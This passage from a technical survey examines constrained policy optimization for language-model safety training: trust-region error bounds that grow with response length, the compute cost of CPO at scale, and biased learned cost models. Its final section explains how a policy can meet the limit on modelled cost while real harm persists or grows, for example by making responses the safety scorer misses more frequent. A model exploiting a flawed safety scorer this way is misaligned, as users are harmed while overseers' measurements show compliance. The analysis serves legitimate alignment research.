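- **In the gradient.** *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) projects the safety gradient onto directions that should leave the model's general abilities intact. This protects those abilities but sets no limit on cost.

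None of these methods solves CPO's convex subproblem.

### How the error grows with the length of a response

Language-model training usually has no discounting, so γ = 1 and the horizon term in CPO's bound is infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* and *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* instead derive bounds for responses of T tokens. Their bounds are for reward, but the same argument works with a cost that is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, so that the expected cost is the rate of harmful responses.

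The derivation resembles that of CPO's bound. If the total variation between the old and new models' next-token probabilities is at most α after any possible text, the expected cost advantage at each token is at most 2α, and the chance that the two texts already differ before token t is at most (t−1)α. Adding up twice the product of these two numbers over the response gives an error of at most 2T(T−1)α². If δ is the largest KL divergence at any token, Pinsker's inequality turns this into

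error ≤ T(T−1)δ

*Trust Region Masking* also derives a tighter bound that grows with T^1.5. It is tighter because the KL divergence between two models' texts adds up token by token, while total variation grows only with the square root of that divergence. The table gives both bounds for δ = 0.0001.

| Tokens in response | Error bound, T(T−1)δ | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.2 |
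| 4,096 | 1,677 | 35 |
| 32,768 | 107,000 | 740 |

A harm rate can't exceed 1, so neither bound is useful for a response of a few thousand tokens. Under the T(T−1)δ bound, limiting the error to 5 percentage points at 4,096 tokens would require a δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Bounds based on mixing don't help either, because two different texts stay different no matter how many tokens follow.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* also uses the KL divergence of the whole response in its tightest bounds. If that divergence is 0.01 over 4,096 tokens, the error is at most 8.2, or 4.1 with direct measurements of total variation. Both limits are above 1, although the paper calls its guarantee non-vacuous.

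Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler, useful limit in this case. If the total KL divergence is 0.01, the two models' distributions over whole responses differ by a total variation of at most 0.07, so the harm rate can't rise by more than 7 percentage points, whatever the surrogate predicts. This limit doesn't depend on response length, but keeping it low requires very small updates. Capping the rise at 1 point would require a total KL divergence of at most 0.0002, or about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per token.

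Practical training allows much larger changes. The masking method discards every sampled response in which some token's KL divergence exceeds a threshold, which was 0.05 in one of the paper's successful runs, or 500 times the value in the table. Discarding a response also leaves the model unchanged. The guarantee requires the divergence to stay within the threshold after every text the model could reach, but the algorithm checks only the texts it sampled.

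PPO, which Safe RLHF uses, controls these changes even less directly. It limits the ratio between a sampled token's new and old probabilities, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, so PPO allows the change, even though it moves 19 percentage points of probability to other tokens. If that token begins a refusal and the other tokens begin harmful answers, this change could raise the harm rate for that prompt by 19 percentage points.

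Early tokens matter most because all later tokens depend on them. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou et al., 2026) shows that a token's weight in the error bound is proportional to the number of tokens that follow it. In a 4,096-token response, the first token has 4,095 times the weight of the second-to-last. The paper's method therefore sets stricter limits on early tokens and caps the average policy change up to each point. This improved results on mathematics problems, but the bound still grows with T². Setting the cap on the average to half the single-token limit would only halve the bound, from 1,677 to about 840.

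Language models also break the surrogate's assumption that the old policy generated the training data. Many systems generate text with one program and train with another, and small numerical differences between the programs change the token probabilities. In a model that sends each token through only some of its parts, a rounding difference can change which parts are used and move a probability from 0.9 to 0.001. The policy that generated the data can therefore differ from the policy being trained before the update begins, and a smaller step cannot remove that difference.

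### Why CPO's own step is rare at this scale

CPO never stores the matrix H, but each update would still take a lot of computation and memory for a model with 7 billion parameters. Ten conjugate gradient iterations for reward and ten for cost would require 20 products with H, each taking about as much computation as a gradient. The method also needs several working vectors with one entry per parameter, each taking up 28 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Computing the products on a tenth of the data, as TRPO does, would save time but wouldn't reduce the memory these vectors need.

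*LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, cites the heavy computation that such second-order steps require as a reason to prefer PPO to TRPO for language models. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses curvature, but only for the model's last layer. *TROLL* (2025) avoids H by working on the token probabilities directly. For each token, it finds the distribution closest to the proposed one that stays within a KL limit of the old one. This enforces a trust region but includes no cost limit.

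Sampling noise could be a problem even with enough computing power. The earlier estimate of CPO's worst misprediction grows with the square root of the number of parameters per sampled step. The point mass on the circle task had about 0.056 parameters per step. A model with 7 billion parameters and a million tokens per batch would have 7,000, so the estimate would be about 350 times larger, all else being equal. The real increase is probably much smaller, since many parameters barely affect the output. Training only a small set of added parameters, as Han did, would reduce the noise and the computation.

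No published work seems to use CPO's full update to train a language model's own parameters. The closest variant is in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025), which uses a CPO-style step, with conjugate gradients and a KL limit of 0.01, to train a small network that manages two language models. The network has three layers of 64 units, and the language models themselves don't change. In each of up to four rounds, the network accepts the cheap model's answer, accepts the expensive model's answer or asks for another round. The method cut costs by up to 30% compared with other approaches while meeting its reliability target.

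With only four decisions, T(T−1)δ is 0.12, so a trust-region bound could be informative here if the KL limit held in every state. But Si and colleagues get their reliability guarantee from adjusting a threshold during training and calibrating it on held-out questions afterwards, not from the CPO step. The CPO step requires only an upper estimate of reliability to reach the target, so the true reliability can still be below it.

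### When the cost model is wrong

All these bounds apply to the cost the algorithm measures. For a language model, this cost is usually the output of another neural network, and a trust region cannot correct that network's errors. So a policy can meet the limit on modelled cost and still cause the harm the limit was meant to prevent.

Han works out the effect on a Lagrangian method. If the multiplier settles between zero and its maximum, the harm rate according to the scorer equals the limit. The true harm rate is then

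limit − b

where b is the amount by which the scorer overstates harm on average. With a limit of 10%, a scorer that understates harm by 5 points lets the true rate settle at 15%. A scorer that overstates it by 16 points demands a true rate of −6%, which is impossible, so the multiplier rises to its maximum.

Han observed such a failure in a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The limits were 10% for helping with harmful requests and 10% for refusing legitimate ones. The scorer estimated the refusal rate on legitimate requests at 18%, but the rate was 2% based on labels from a separate judge. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising, which discouraged the model from refusing. The limits reduced harmful responses to test prompts only from 8.9% to 7.6%. After Han corrected the scorer's averages with labelled examples, harmful responses fell to 4.8%. The share of legitimate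 requests that the model refused rose from 1.3% to 4.0%, still within the limit.

A correction for a classifier's bias can become outdated as the language model learns. The cost models in Safe RLHF classified about 85% to 96% of test responses correctly. Suppose a classifier is right 86% of the time for harmful and harmless responses alike. If 53% of responses are harmful, it flags 52%. If training reduces the true rate to 2.5%, it flags about 16%, most of them harmless. The same classifier has gone from understating the harmful rate by about 1 point to overstating it by about 13. Han found that the scorer's bias on harm shifted during training, and therefore used labelled responses from throughout a training run.

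Pandit and colleagues trace some errors to how Safe RLHF trains its cost model. When training compares two harmless responses, it raises the cost of the one ranked less safe. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. They also found that alarming words affect the model's ratings. For example, it rated as unsafe a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Their replacement, trained on safety labels alone, still disagrees with human judgements about 8% of the time.

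Training can also make undetected harm more common. Suppose half of a model's responses are harmful, and the cost model detects all of them except one type, which makes up 5% of all responses. Training can bring the modelled cost down to zero without making that type less common. If those responses score well on helpfulness, training will make them more frequent. A held-out safety test won't reveal the problem if it relies on the same cost model.

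A limit on average cost also applies only to the mix of prompts used in training. Han tested the corrected method on HADES, a set of attacks, unseen in training, that hide harmful requests in images. Harmful responses fell from 28.9% to 12.8%, still above the 10% limit.
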